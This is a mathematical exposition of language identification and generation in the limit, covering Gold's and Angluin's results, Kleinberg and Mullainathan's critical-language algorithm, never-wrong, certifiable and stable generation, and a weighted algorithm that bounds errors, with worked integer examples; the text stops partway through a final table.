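# Can a language learner be guaranteed to produce only valid or safe strings? Results on identification and generation in the limit

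## How a learner identifies a language or generates from it

Language identification in the limit and language generation in the limit are two mathematical models of learning from examples. In both, a learner sees strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and knows only a list of languages that includes the unknown one. The learner must eventually name the language in the identification model, and produce new strings that belong to it in the generation model. E. Mark Gold published the identification model in 1967, partly out of interest in how children learn to speak, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists of languages allow identification. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proposed the generation model as a bare specification of the task that large language models perform, with no assumptions about probabilities or about how a language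 model works inside.

A "language" here is a set of strings, which need not be sentences. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat the unknown language as the set of correct statements about the world, so any output outside it counts as a hallucination. The practical question is then when we can guarantee that a learner given only examples of allowed strings will not output a forbidden one.

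Whether a learner can be guaranteed to produce only safe strings depends on which of two meanings "safe" has. In the first, every string the learner outputs, including the first, must belong to the unknown target language. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language and allows early mistakes, but from some finite time on, the learner's strings must belong to the target language and not to the harmful one. A theorem about one kind of safety does not automatically apply to the other.

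### The game

The game uses a countable universe of strings. The examples below use integers, since the strings in any countable set can be numbered. A language is an infinite set of strings from this universe. Gold also allowed finite languages, but a learner that must keep producing new strings would eventually run out of strings in a finite language. The collection is a countable list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, possibly with repetitions, and the learner knows the list in advance.

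Before the first round, an adversary secretly picks a target language K from the collection. In each round it reveals one string of K, and the learner responds with the name of a language (in practice, its position on the list) in identification or with a string in generation. The adversary may reveal the strings in any order and repeat them, but every string of K must appear in some round. Sₜ denotes the set of strings revealed by the end of round t, and a language is consistent at that point if it contains all of Sₜ.

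Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are correct, and the adversary never presents a string labeled as outside K, although Gold also studied a version with such negative examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the learner a membership oracle, which answers whether a given string w belongs to a given candidate Lᵢ. To use the oracle to check whether w is in K, the learner would need to know K's position on the list.

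### Naming the language

A learner identifies K in the limit if, from some finite round on, every language it names is K. It identifies a collection if the same learner succeeds for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K. The definition has to speak of whole collections because any single language is trivial: a learner that always names L₁ identifies L₁. (In Gold's original version the learner must also settle on one description of the language, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, explain in their survey. If K occurs twice on the list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept either copy.)

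"In the limit" means that the learner has no deadline for reaching a correct guess, which matters even when there are only two candidate languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner can identify either one by guessing the even-length language until it sees an odd-length string, then switching permanently to the set of all strings. But the adversary can withhold odd-length strings for any number of steps, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, and a learner that has seen only even-length strings cannot know whether its guess is right.

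Identification can fail when there are infinitely many candidate languages. Gold's example starts with the collection of all finite languages, which is identifiable because the learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far. Gold proved that if one infinite language is added, no learner can identify the new collection. The same argument works when every language is infinite, which is easy to check with a concrete collection.

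Let N be the set of all positive integers. For each odd m, let Eₘ be the set {1, …, m} together with all the positive even numbers. So E₁ is {1, 2, 4, 6, 8, …} and E₃ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, …}. Even values of m are left out because Eₘ would then be the same set as Eₘ₋₁. These languages form a growing chain inside N, with E₁ inside E₃, E₃ inside E₅, and so on.

Suppose some learner identifies this collection. The adversary begins as if the target were E₁ and reveals 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. If it continued forever, it would enumerate E₁, so the learner must name E₁ in some round. The adversary then reveals 3, which is not in E₁, and resumes the even numbers where it left off, as if the target had been E₃ all along. By the same reasoning, the learner must eventually name E₃. The adversary then reveals 5 and moves up to E₅. It continues in this way, revealing at least one new even number in each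 stage before it moves up.

If at some stage the learner never names the current Eₘ, the adversary stays in that stage, and the learner fails on the target Eₘ. Otherwise the stages go on forever, and the adversary reveals every odd and even number, so it enumerates N, which is a legitimate target. But the learner has then made infinitely many wrong guesses (E₁, E₃, E₅ and so on), so it never settles on N. In both cases, the learner fails to identify the collection.

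The adversary could write down the entire enumeration before round 1 instead of reacting to each guess. The learner is a fixed rule that maps examples to guesses, so the adversary could work out every guess beforehand. The argument also assumes no limit on computation, so a learner with unlimited computing power fails in the same way.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan present a version with arithmetic progressions of integers. The adversary extends a block of consecutive integers in both directions. The learner keeps guessing a progression with a smallest element, but the target is the set of all integers. The regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, also form an unidentifiable collection, as do the context-free languages, a larger family that simple grammars produce.

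### Angluin's condition

The danger in learning from positive examples is guessing too large a language. If the learner's guess properly contains K, no example will ever contradict it, whereas if the guess is missing some string of K, the adversary must eventually reveal that string and the learner can correct itself.

Angluin's condition addresses this by requiring every language in the collection to have a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can name L without the risk that the true target is a smaller language contained in L.

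In the collection above, N has no such set. For any finite set T of positive integers, let m be an odd number at least as large as everything in T. Then Eₘ contains T but is a proper subset of N, because it lacks the odd numbers above m. So no finite set of examples can justify guessing N.

Every other language Eₘ in the collection has a tell-tale consisting of the single number m, because any candidate that contains the odd number m contains all of Eₘ. So only N prevents identification. Without N, a learner can identify every remaining language by naming Eₘ for the largest odd m it has seen.

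To prove that tell-tales suffice, let the learner in round t name the first language among the first t on the list that is consistent with the strings seen so far and whose tell-tale it has seen in full. (If there is none, it names anything.) Consider a language Lᵢ that comes before K on the list and differs from it. If Lᵢ lacks some string of K, the adversary eventually reveals that string, and Lᵢ is no longer consistent. If instead Lᵢ properly contains K, then K does not contain the whole tell-tale of Lᵢ, because no listed language properly contained in Lᵢ does. The adversary shows only strings of K, so the learner never sees that whole tell-tale and never names Lᵢ. Only finitely many languages come before K, so after finitely many rounds none of them can keep the learner from naming K.

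The converse also holds. Suppose a learner identifies a collection, and let L be one of its languages. There must be some finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner names L and goes on naming it whatever further strings of L it sees. Otherwise the adversary could always find a continuation within L that provokes a wrong guess, and by working through the strings of L between these provocations it would enumerate L while the learner erred infinitely often. Let T be the set of strings in that finite sequence. If a candidate contained T and lay properly inside L, the adversary could present the sequence and then enumerate the smaller candidate, and the learner would keep naming L and be wrong. So T is a tell-tale. (For a learner that has to be a computer program there is an extra requirement: some procedure must be able to list the tell-tale of each language, and it is not enough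 that tell-tales exist.)

Some useful collections do satisfy the tell-tale condition. Angluin showed that a collection satisfies it if each string belongs to only finitely many candidates, a property called finite thickness. For any string w in L, only finitely many candidates smaller than L and contained in it include w. Each of these lacks some string of L, so w together with one missing string from each is a tell-tale for L. The collection of N and the Eₘ does not have finite thickness, because the number 2 belongs to every language in it.

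A small change to a family of languages can determine whether it is identifiable. Lange and colleagues describe a family of simple expressions that build strings from letters by joining and repetition. The resulting languages are identifiable if "repeat" means one or more times, but not if it means zero or more times, at least over an alphabet of two or more letters. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) states more generally that identification works only for highly restricted families.

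### Producing strings instead of a name

A learner generates from K in the limit if, from some finite round on, it outputs only strings in K that the adversary has not yet revealed. This is a weaker requirement than identification because the learner does not have to know what K is.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the difference between identification and generation is as large as it could be. A single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable collection, including the regular languages, the context-free languages, and the collection of N and the Eₘ.

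The obvious strategy of working down the list does not achieve it. With this strategy, a learner outputs strings from L₁ until an example rules L₁ out, then moves to L₂, and so on. It gets stuck on any language that comes before K on the list and properly contains K, because no example from K can rule that language out. For instance, if N comes first and the target is E₁, the learner never moves past N. If it always outputs the smallest number it has not seen, it will eventually reach 3 and then output 3 forever.

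So the learner has to move on from hypotheses that no example has refuted, towards smaller languages. One would like to pick the smallest consistent language, since a string from a smaller language also belongs to the larger ones that contain it. In general there is no smallest one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each language only with the finitely many that precede it on the list. They call a language critical in round t if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that comes before it. (A language counts as lying inside itself and inside any copy of itself.) The rule for generation is then:

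1. In round t, look only at the first t languages on the list.
2. Find the ones that are critical, and take the last of these.
3. Output the first string of that language, in some fixed order of the universe, that the adversary has not revealed.

If none of the first t languages is consistent, the learner outputs anything.

To see why this works, let K be the language in position k. Any of the k − 1 languages before it that does not contain K lacks some string of K, and the adversary has to reveal that string in some round. After finitely many rounds, all such languages are inconsistent with the revealed strings, so every consistent language before K contains K. From then on, K is critical in every round.

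Critical languages are nested. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are both critical and i is smaller than j, then Lᵢ is consistent and comes before Lⱼ, so Lⱼ lies inside Lᵢ by the definition of critical.

Now suppose K is critical in some round from k onwards. The learner looks at K in that round, so the last critical language is either K or a language further down the list, and in both cases it lies inside K. The learner outputs an unseen string of that language, which is also an unseen string of K. The same holds in every later round, which proves the theorem.

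The proof does not require the learner to identify which critical language is K. The learner may well generate forever from languages strictly smaller than K, which reduces how much of K its outputs cover. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as generating from an ever-smaller subset of K.

The proof depends on the collection being countable, because it uses the fact that only finitely many languages come before K. A later paper, *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025), gives an uncountable collection for which no learner can generate. It contains every set of integers that includes all the integers from some point upwards, and every set that includes all the negative integers. The adversary starts to reveal consecutive integers upwards from some point. The learner must eventually output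 a larger integer that it has not seen, since the target might contain all of them. The adversary then decides never to reveal that integer, reveals the next negative number instead, and starts again further up. Over infinitely many stages, the adversary enumerates all the negative integers and some positive ones, which together form a language in the collection, and the learner makes an error in every stage.

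### What the membership oracle can do

The rule as stated requires the learner to determine whether one infinite language is contained in another. A membership oracle cannot settle that, because it answers about one string at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead compare the languages only up to a cutoff. With the universe of strings in a fixed order u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, a language is critical up to m if it is consistent and each of its strings among the first m also belongs to every consistent language before it on the list. The learner can check this with finitely many questions to the oracle.

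In round t, the learner raises m one step at a time. At each step it finds the last language among the first t that is critical up to m, and it stops when that language contains an unseen string among the first m. In the paper's worked example, the learner starts round 5 by searching L₅. Among the first twelve strings, every member of L₅ is also in L₃. The fourteenth string is in L₅ but not in L₃, so L₅ is no longer critical, and the learner switches to L₃ and outputs the fifteenth string.

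This search always ends. As m rises, a language can stop being critical but can never become critical again, so the last critical language can only move toward the start of the list, at most t − 1 times in a round. After the final change, the learner is searching one fixed infinite language, so it must find an unseen string. The output is also valid in the limit. Once K is critical in the full sense, it is critical up to every m. The nesting argument then applies to the first m strings of each language, and the learner draws its output from these strings.

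### A few rounds, with errors

The order of the list affects how the algorithm behaves. Suppose the list is N, E₅, E₃, E₁, E₇, E₉, E₁₁ and onwards in increasing order, and the target is E₁. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on.

| Round | Adversary reveals | Language that joins the search | Last critical language | Output | In the target E₁? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N | N | 2 | yes |
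| 2 | 2 | E₅ | E₅ | 3 | no |
| 3 | 4 | E₃ | E₃ | 3 | no |
| 4 | 6 | E₁ | E₁ | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 8 | E₇ | E₁ | 10 | yes |
| 6 | 10 | E₉ | E₁ | 12 | yes |

In round 5 the learner adds the language E₇ to its search. E₇ is consistent but is not contained in E₁, so it is not critical. The same is true of every later language. All outputs from round 4 on are correct.

The learner cannot tell that its output 3 was an error in rounds 2 and 3. Its examples in those rounds were equally compatible with the target E₃, for which 3 would have been correct both times. It can never find out later either, because however many even numbers the adversary reveals, the next string might still be 3.

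The adversary that prevents identification does not prevent valid generation here. It can treat the last critical language as the learner's guess and use Gold's strategy on this list, revealing 3 after round 4, then 8, 5, 10, 7, and so on. The last critical language then changes from E₁ to E₃ to E₅ to E₇ and never settles, and the target is N, which the learner abandoned after round 1. Every output is still valid because all of these languages are subsets of N.

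The theorem does not limit the number of early errors. The run above had two, but a list that began with N, E₉₉, E₉₇ and continued down to E₁ would have produced 49 with the same target and the same examples. Even for a fixed list, the adversary can prolong the errors. Suppose the collection has two languages, the positive multiples of 2 followed by the positive multiples of 3, and the target is the multiples of 3. The adversary reveals 6, 12, 18, 24 and so on for a million rounds. Both languages remain consistent, and the second does not lie inside the first, so only the multiples of 2 are critical. The learner outputs 2 in each round and makes a million errors. When the adversary reveals 3, as it must at some point, the multiples of 2 are no longer consistent and the errors stop, so the learner still succeeds at generation in the limit.

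Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare such early outputs to hallucinations, because they belong to a language that fits the examples but not to the actual target. A learner that has to be safe from its first output can't make even one such error. The learner could have avoided all of the million errors by outputting unseen multiples of 6, which belong to both candidates.

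## A learner that must never be wrong

The multiples of 6 were safe outputs because they belonged to both candidates. A learner that must never be wrong has to find new strings with the same guarantee in every round, starting with the first.

### Which outputs are certain to be valid

The closure of a set of examples is the set of strings that belong to every candidate language consistent with those examples. It always contains the examples themselves. *Language Generation in the Limit* points out that if the closure contains any other string, the learner can safely output that string, because K is one of the consistent languages and therefore contains the whole closure.

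No string outside the closure is certain to be valid. Suppose the learner sees a set S of examples and outputs such a string w. Then some candidate language L that is consistent with S does not contain w. Since L contains all of S, the adversary could have picked L as the target and revealed the same strings in the same order. A deterministic learner would have output w in that game too, and w would have been an error. Randomizing doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any string that the learner has some chance of outputting.

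So a never-wrong learner can output only unseen strings from the closure, and what it can achieve depends on how large the closure is.

### Speaking in every round

Suppose the learner must output a string in every round, starting right after the first example. It can do this without ever being wrong if and only if every group of candidate languages that has one string in common has infinitely many in common.

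The condition is sufficient because the languages consistent with the examples all contain the revealed strings, and so always form such a group. Their intersection is the closure. If the closure is infinite, it still contains unseen strings after any number of rounds.

This condition is also necessary. Suppose some group of languages shares at least one string but only finitely many, and let F be the set of shared strings. The adversary first reveals all of F. Every language in the group is consistent with F, so the closure of F lies inside the group's intersection, which is F itself. Any new string the learner outputs is therefore missing from some language in the group, and the adversary makes that language the target.

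The groups may be infinite, and checking only the finite ones is not enough. Let N be the set of positive integers, and take the languages N∖{i}, each of which omits a single number i. Any finite number of these languages have infinitely many integers in common. But all the languages that contain 1 have only that number in common, since each larger integer i is missing from N∖{i}.

One collection that passes has a language for each positive integer n, consisting of the multiples of n. Suppose the adversary reveals 12. The target could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The numbers common to all six languages are the multiples of 12, so the learner can output 24. If the adversary then reveals 18, the multiples of 4 and of 12 are no longer consistent. The closure grows to the multiples of 6, and any unseen one (6, 24 or 30, say) is safe, even though the learner still doesn't know which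 of the four remaining languages is the target. In general, the closure is always infinite because it consists of all multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples.

A learner that must never be wrong can fail even when there are only two candidate languages. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) considers any two languages that share only finitely many strings. For example, let Oₘ be the odd counterpart of the earlier Eₘ, which contains {1, …, m} and all the positive odd numbers. (From here on, m may also be even.) Then E₃ and O₃ share exactly 1, 2 and 3. When the adversary reveals 1 and then 2, the learner can safely output 3 each time. Once the adversary has revealed 3, the learner has to output a number above 3. The adversary can then make that output wrong by choosing O₃ as the target if the number is even and E₃ if it is odd.

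This pair of languages is about as easy as a learning problem gets, because the next new example lets a learner identify the target. Even so, the learner cannot avoid error entirely, though it makes just one error if it outputs the shared strings until they run out. Kleinberg and colleagues go on to ask how few errors a learner can make in general.

### Permission to abstain

The learner avoids this trap if the rules let it abstain. We write ⊥ for an abstention, which is neither a string nor an error. A learner that always abstains is never wrong, so it is natural to also require that, for every target and every enumeration, the learner outputs a string in every round from some finite round on. We call this speaking for good.

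A never-wrong learner that eventually speaks for good exists exactly when every target contains a finite sample whose closure is infinite.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, let the learner output an unseen string from the closure whenever there is one, and abstain otherwise. This learner is never wrong. Let K be the target and T a finite subset of K with an infinite closure. The adversary eventually reveals all of T. From then on, every language consistent with the examples contains T, so the closure of the examples includes the closure of T and is therefore infinite. The learner never has to abstain again.

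For the converse, suppose every finite sample from some target K has a finite closure. The adversary reveals one string of K and then the rest of that string's closure, all of which lies in K. Every language consistent with the first string contains this closure, so revealing it rules out no candidate and the closure doesn't grow. The learner has now seen every string it could be sure of, so it must abstain. The adversary then reveals the first string of K it has not yet shown, fills up the new closure in the same way, and forces another abstention. By repeating this, the adversary enumerates K while the learner abstains infinitely often.

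Neither half of the proof needs the learner to identify K. For example, Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider arithmetic progressions, some of which have a smallest element while others extend forever in both directions. The learner cannot infer the step from one example i, and the closure of that example is just {i}. After two examples i < j, the target must also contain j + (j − i), j + 2(j − i) and so on, because the true step divides j − i. The learner therefore abstains until it sees a second number and is right in every later round, even though it cannot identify the target in the limit. By contrast, a learner can identify the languages N∖{i} by guessing that the smallest number it has not seen is the missing one, but every finite sample is its own closure, so a never-wrong learner abstains forever.

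Every finite collection of languages passes the test. For any target K, there are only finitely many groups of candidates that include K and have a finite intersection. Together, these intersections contain finitely many strings, so K, being infinite, has a string w outside all of them. The group of all candidates that contain w includes K, and its intersection must be infinite because w is in none of the finite ones. The single example w therefore has an infinite closure. With E₃ and O₃, the example 4 works for E₃ and 5 works for O₃.

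The test can fail for infinite collections, even countable ones. One example is the collection made up of N, all the languages Eₘ and all the languages Oₘ. If m is the largest number in a finite sample T, then Eₘ and Oₘ both contain {1, …, m} and hence T, but above m one has only even numbers and the other only odd ones. So the closure of T lies inside {1, …, m}.

This holds for samples from every language in the collection, so no target guarantees that the learner will eventually stop abstaining. It can sometimes output a string. After seeing 1 and 6, for example, it can safely output 2 or 4, because E₁ and O₆ share only 1, 2, 4 and 6. But if the target is E₁ and the adversary reveals it in increasing order, the closure never contains anything new and the learner abstains in every round. The algorithm based on critical languages does generate from this collection in the limit, but only by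 outputting strings that are not guaranteed to be in the target.

The same trade-off appears in a collection that *Language Generation in the Limit* uses to show that closure alone is not enough. Each language is an increasing arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of integers. Any examples seen so far might all come from the finite set, so the closure never contains an unseen string. Yet a learner that takes the two largest examples i < j and outputs j + (j − i) is right from some point on, because the two largest examples eventually both come from the progression.

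The criterion above assumes a learner that knows the whole collection and has unlimited computing power. The critical-language algorithm needs only the membership oracle, but the oracle is not enough for a never-wrong learner facing an infinite list. To output w safely, the learner has to know that every consistent language on the list contains w, and after finitely many queries there are always languages it has not checked. A learner that knows the list only through the oracle can therefore never safely output any string.

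### How long the silence can last

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, introduced the closure dimension, which measures how long a learner may have to wait. The closure dimension of a collection is the largest d for which some d distinct strings, all in at least one common candidate, have a finite closure. It is infinite if there is no largest d, and 0 if every single example has an infinite closure. The 0 case is therefore the condition for speaking in every round. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same number as the size of the largest finite intersection of any group of candidates. The two descriptions agree because a finite intersection is its own closure.

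The multiples of n have closure dimension 0, the arithmetic progressions 1, the pair E₃ and O₃ 3, and the collection of N, the Eₘ and the Oₘ has infinite closure dimension. (Li and colleagues also give the value 0 for convex polygons in the plane, with points as strings. This looks like a slip. Ever smaller triangles around a point have only that point in common, so one example has a finite closure. Two examples force the whole segment between them, and the value should be 1. Their theorems are unaffected.)

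A collection is uniformly generatable if there is a single number d such that, after any d distinct examples from any target, the learner's outputs are all valid and unseen. Li and colleagues prove that a collection has this property exactly when its closure dimension is finite. If the dimension is C, the learner waits for C + 1 distinct examples, whose closure must be infinite, and then outputs unseen strings from that closure. If the dimension is infinite, the adversary can find arbitrarily large samples with finite closures, reveal all of one such closure, and force an error on the next output.

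A uniform generator may make errors before it has seen d examples, but it could abstain until then instead. After d examples, its outputs are valid for every consistent target, so they lie in the closure. Uniform generation is thus never-wrong generation in which the learner abstains for at most a fixed number of examples.

The size of a collection has little to do with whether generation is possible. Li and colleagues consider all the sets that consist of the integers up to 0 plus any set of positive integers. This collection is uncountable, but its closure dimension is 0 because every set in it contains all the integers up to 0. The collection in the previous section is also uncountable, but it allows no generation at all.

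Li and colleagues place non-uniform generation between uniform generation and generation in the limit. The number of examples needed may depend on the target but not on the order in which the adversary reveals them. They show that every countable collection allows non-uniform generation, a result that Charikar and Pabbaraju proved independently. The learner considers only the first n languages on the list, which have a finite closure dimension because there are finitely many of them. It raises n as soon as it has seen more distinct examples than the closure dimension of the longer list. It always outputs from the closure computed within the first n languages. Once n reaches the position of the target K on the list, every output is valid. Before that, the learner acts as if the target were among the first n languages, so its outputs may be invalid.

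This kind of guarantee does not carry over to a learner that must be certain. Let E₁ = {1, 2, 4, 6, …} and, for each j, let Lⱼ consist of 2, 4, …, 2j and all the odd numbers from 3 up. One non-uniform generator outputs even numbers until it sees an odd number other than 1, and then outputs odd numbers. It is right on E₁ from the first round, and on Lⱼ once it has seen j + 1 distinct examples, since Lⱼ contains only j even numbers. A never-wrong learner also eventually starts answering and never stops, because the example 1 can only come from E₁ and the example 3 guarantees all the larger odd numbers. But if the target is E₁, the adversary can hold back 1 and show 2, 4, 6 and so on for as long as it likes. The learner cannot answer until 1 appears, so there is no limit on the number of examples it may need. The non-uniform generator is right throughout that time, even though the examples have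 not ruled out every Lⱼ.

### Certifiable and stable generation

Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (October 2026) start from that missing knowledge in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, since someone who trains a model wants to know when it is ready to use. In their version of the game, the learner outputs an infinite set of strings in each round, as if saving a copy of the model that could be sampled indefinitely. The output is correct if every string in the set belongs to K.

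Certifiable generation adds a certificate, a rule that maps the examples to 0 or 1. Whenever the certificate returns 1, the learner's current set must lie inside every candidate language consistent with the examples. For every target and every enumeration, the certificate must also return 1 in some round.

Stable generation, which Kalavasis and colleagues introduced, is weaker than certifiable generation. From some finite round on, the learner must output the same subset of K every time, but it need not detect when this has happened. A learner that has certified a set can keep outputting it forever, so certifiable generation implies stable generation.

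Mansouri and colleagues prove that a collection is certifiably generatable exactly when every target K has a finite subset T such that the languages containing T have an infinite intersection. This is the criterion derived above for the abstaining learner, although the models differ slightly. Before it has a certificate, their learner may output anything, while the abstaining learner outputs ⊥. Their learner must also certify an infinite set, which makes one half of the proof immediate, since the closure contains that set and so is infinite too. A learner that outputs one string at a time might be able to guarantee that its next string is valid without being able to guarantee this for infinitely many strings, so the proof above needed an adversary that fills up each closure.

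Li, Raman and Tewari had already described a property called "Eventually Unbounded Closure", which requires the closure to become infinite after finitely many examples in any valid sequence. If the sequences are full enumerations of a target, this is again the same condition. They used it to find collections that allow generation in the limit, but did not ask whether the learner can detect that its output is correct.

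The criterion for stable generation answers a question that Kalavasis and colleagues had left open. It asks for an assignment of a finite set T_L ⊆ L to each language L, with two properties:

- All the languages with the same assigned set have an infinite intersection.
- If L contains the set assigned to L′ and L′ contains the set assigned to L, then the two sets are equal.

Given such an assignment, the learner looks for a consistent language L whose assigned set T_L it has seen in full, and outputs the intersection of all languages with that assigned set. Once it has seen all of T_K, any L it picks contains T_K, because L contains every example seen so far. K also contains T_L, because the adversary reveals only strings of K. By the second property, T_L = T_K, so from then on the learner always outputs the same infinite subset of K.

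For the languages N∖{i}, the assigned set can be {1, …, i − 1}. If i < j, the set assigned to N∖{j} contains i, so it is not a subset of N∖{i}, and the second property holds. The resulting learner guesses that the smallest unseen number is the missing one. That number could still appear later, a possibility that a certificate would have to rule out.

*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) gives a similar criterion for generation in the limit, covering collections of any size. Each language is again assigned a finite set of its own strings. At any point in the game, the consistent languages whose assigned sets have appeared in full, if there are any, must share infinitely many strings. For a certificate, all the consistent languages must share infinitely many strings, whether or not their assigned sets have appeared in full.

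Mansouri and colleagues show that uniform generation implies certifiable generation, which implies stable generation, which implies generation in the limit. They also show that none of these implications can be reversed. The last three collections in this table come from them or from Kalavasis and colleagues. In the second row, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are infinite sets of odd numbers with no element in common. All four collections are countable, so generation in the limit is possible for each.

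| Collection | Uniform | Certifiable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The multiples of n, for each n | yes | yes | yes |
| {2, 4, …, 2i} together with Aᵢ, for each i | no | yes | yes |
| N∖{i}, for each i | no | no | yes |
| N, and N∖{i} for each i | no | no | no |

In the second collection, a single odd number is enough to identify the target. But the adversary can begin with 2, 4, …, 2m for any m, and then those m numbers are the only ones sure to be in every remaining candidate.

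The fourth fails because of N. If a learner generates stably, some finite sequence of examples from N must fix its output set for good, as in the proof that identification requires tell-tales. Let i be a number in that set that is not among those examples. The adversary can then continue as if the target were N∖{i}, and the learner will keep a set that contains i. The same argument rules out stable generation for the collection of N, the Eₘ and the Oₘ, because the fixed set would have to fit inside both Eₘ and Oₘ for some m, which is impossible for an infinite set.

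These separations also occur in collections that weren't built to show them, such as the languages defined by patterns. A pattern is a string of variables, such as xxy, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a word, possibly the empty one (the same word for both x's). Suppose the learner sees abab. Whatever the pattern is, doubling each letter in the substituted words doubles each letter of the result, so aabbaabb is also in the target, as are aaabbbaaabbb and all the longer versions. After one non-empty example, the learner can therefore keep producing new strings that are certain to be valid. The empty string belongs to every language in this family and may come first, so the learner abstains for at most one round if the adversary doesn't repeat strings. Yet no learner can identify these languages over a two-letter alphabet. Mansouri and colleagues show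 that if patterns may also contain fixed letters, uniform generation becomes impossible but stable generation remains possible.

### What queries and a teacher add

In a model due to Charikar and Pabbaraju, the learner may ask once per round whether a given string is in the target language K, which the membership oracle cannot answer. Mansouri and colleagues find that any collection that allows generation in the limit with these queries also allows stable generation with them, and this includes every countable collection. The learner asks about all the strings in order and outputs the first language on the list that contains no string that received a "no". Each earlier language that is not a subset of K contains some string outside K, so the learner eventually asks about that string and rules the language out.

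Certainty is harder to achieve. With queries, a collection is certifiably generatable exactly when each target K has a finite set of strings inside it and a finite set of strings outside it such that the candidates that agree with K on all of them have an infinite intersection. Queries make the collection of languages N∖{i} certifiably generatable, because a "no" for the number i identifies the target. They don't do so for the collection made up of N, the Eₘ and the Oₘ. If the target is N, every answer is "yes", so queries give the learner only more positive examples.

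Queries can fall short even when strings outside the target exist and identification is easy. Mansouri and colleagues take a language A = {a₁, a₂, a₃, …} and, for each j, a rival language that replaces aⱼ with a new string mⱼ. A learner can identify the target by naming A until one of the new strings appears. But if the target is A, infinitely many rivals remain possible after any finite number of queries. The learner can be sure that aⱼ is in the target only if it has seen aⱼ or asked about aⱼ or mⱼ, so it can never certify an infinite set of strings.

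A teacher helps in a different way, by choosing which examples appear. A teaching set for K is a finite set of its strings that guarantees success once all of them have appeared, whatever else the adversary has shown and in any order. For ordinary generation in the limit, Li, Han and colleagues proved that one example per language is enough for any countable collection. The idea from the finite case extends to a proof. Assign to the nth language on the list, Lₙ, one of its own strings that lies outside every finite intersection of Lₙ with earlier languages, using a different string for each n. The learner considers only the consistent languages whose assigned strings it has seen, of which there are finitely many. Because these languages are consistent, they all contain the string assigned to the last of them. That string lies outside any such intersection that is finite, so their intersection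 must be infinite, and the learner outputs an unseen member of it. Once K's assigned string has appeared, K is among these languages and the output is valid.

For any n, Mansouri and colleagues construct a countable collection in which a certificate requires n examples for some targets. The construction uses two infinite sets of strings, A and B, with nothing in common. The candidates are A plus at most n − 1 strings of B, B plus at most n − 1 strings of A, and the union of A and B. Once n strings from A have appeared, every remaining candidate contains all of A. But any sample of fewer than n strings fits both A plus the sample and B plus the sample, and these two candidates have only the sample in common. In other collections, the number of examples a certificate requires has no upper limit.

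For finite collections, the argument given earlier shows that one well-chosen example always suffices, but far more may be needed when the examples are arbitrary. Mansouri and colleagues describe pairs of regular languages, each recognisable by a machine with at most a constant times n states, for which 2 to the power n² arbitrary examples do not guarantee a valid next output. A never-wrong learner can still be abstaining after that many examples, although a single example belonging to only one of the two languages would have let it generate from then on.

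## Counting errors instead of forbidding them

A learner that may make a few errors never has to abstain. Uniform and non-uniform generation limit when the last error can occur, while Kleinberg and colleagues judge a learner by how many errors it makes. The two measures can differ greatly.

In their version of the game, the learner outputs a string first in each round, and the adversary then reveals one that it has not revealed before. With the pair E₃ and O₃, a learner that outputs the shared numbers until they run out makes only one error. It also makes only one error with Eₘ and Oₘ when m is a million, but the adversary can delay that error until round 1,000,001 by revealing the million shared numbers first.

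The opening section described a learner that output 2 a million times when the target was the multiples of 3. It made its last error at almost the same point, so the two learners are equally good if judged by the time of the last error.

### Weighting the candidates

For a finite collection, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the number of errors small. It adapts a method by Joshi and colleagues for a related problem, in which a learner sees a correct answer to each question but nobody tells it whether its own answer was correct. Each of the N languages starts with weight 1. In every round:

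1. The learner considers all unrevealed strings and outputs the one whose languages (those that contain it) have the largest total weight.
2. The adversary reveals a string x.
3. A language that lacks x drops to weight 0. A language that contains x but lacks the learner's output doubles its weight. A language that contains both keeps its weight.

The learner can determine which candidates would make its latest output an error, but not whether it is one. The doubling favors those candidates in later rounds.

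This learner makes at most log₂ N errors, rounded down. The proof uses the fact that the total weight never rises above its starting value, N. In a given round, let a be the total weight of the languages that contain both the output and x, b the weight of those that contain x but not the output, and c the weight of those that contain the output but not x. The learner could have output x, which the adversary had not yet revealed, but it chose a string contained in languages of at least as much total weight. So a + b ≤ a + c, and therefore b ≤ c. The new total weight is a + 2b, which is at most a + b + c, which is at most the old total.

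The target contains every revealed string, so its weight never drops to 0. That weight doubles at each error, so after M errors it is 2^M. A single weight cannot exceed the total, so 2^M is at most N.

Here is a run with four languages:

- L₁ = {1, 5, 9, 13, …}
- L₂ = {1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 14, …}
- L₃ = {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 15, …}
- L₄ = {2, 4, 8, 12, 16, …}

The target is L₄, the adversary reveals it in increasing order, and the learner breaks ties by taking the smallest number.

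| Round | Output | Weight behind the output | Adversary reveals | New weights of L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | In the target L₄? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | yes |
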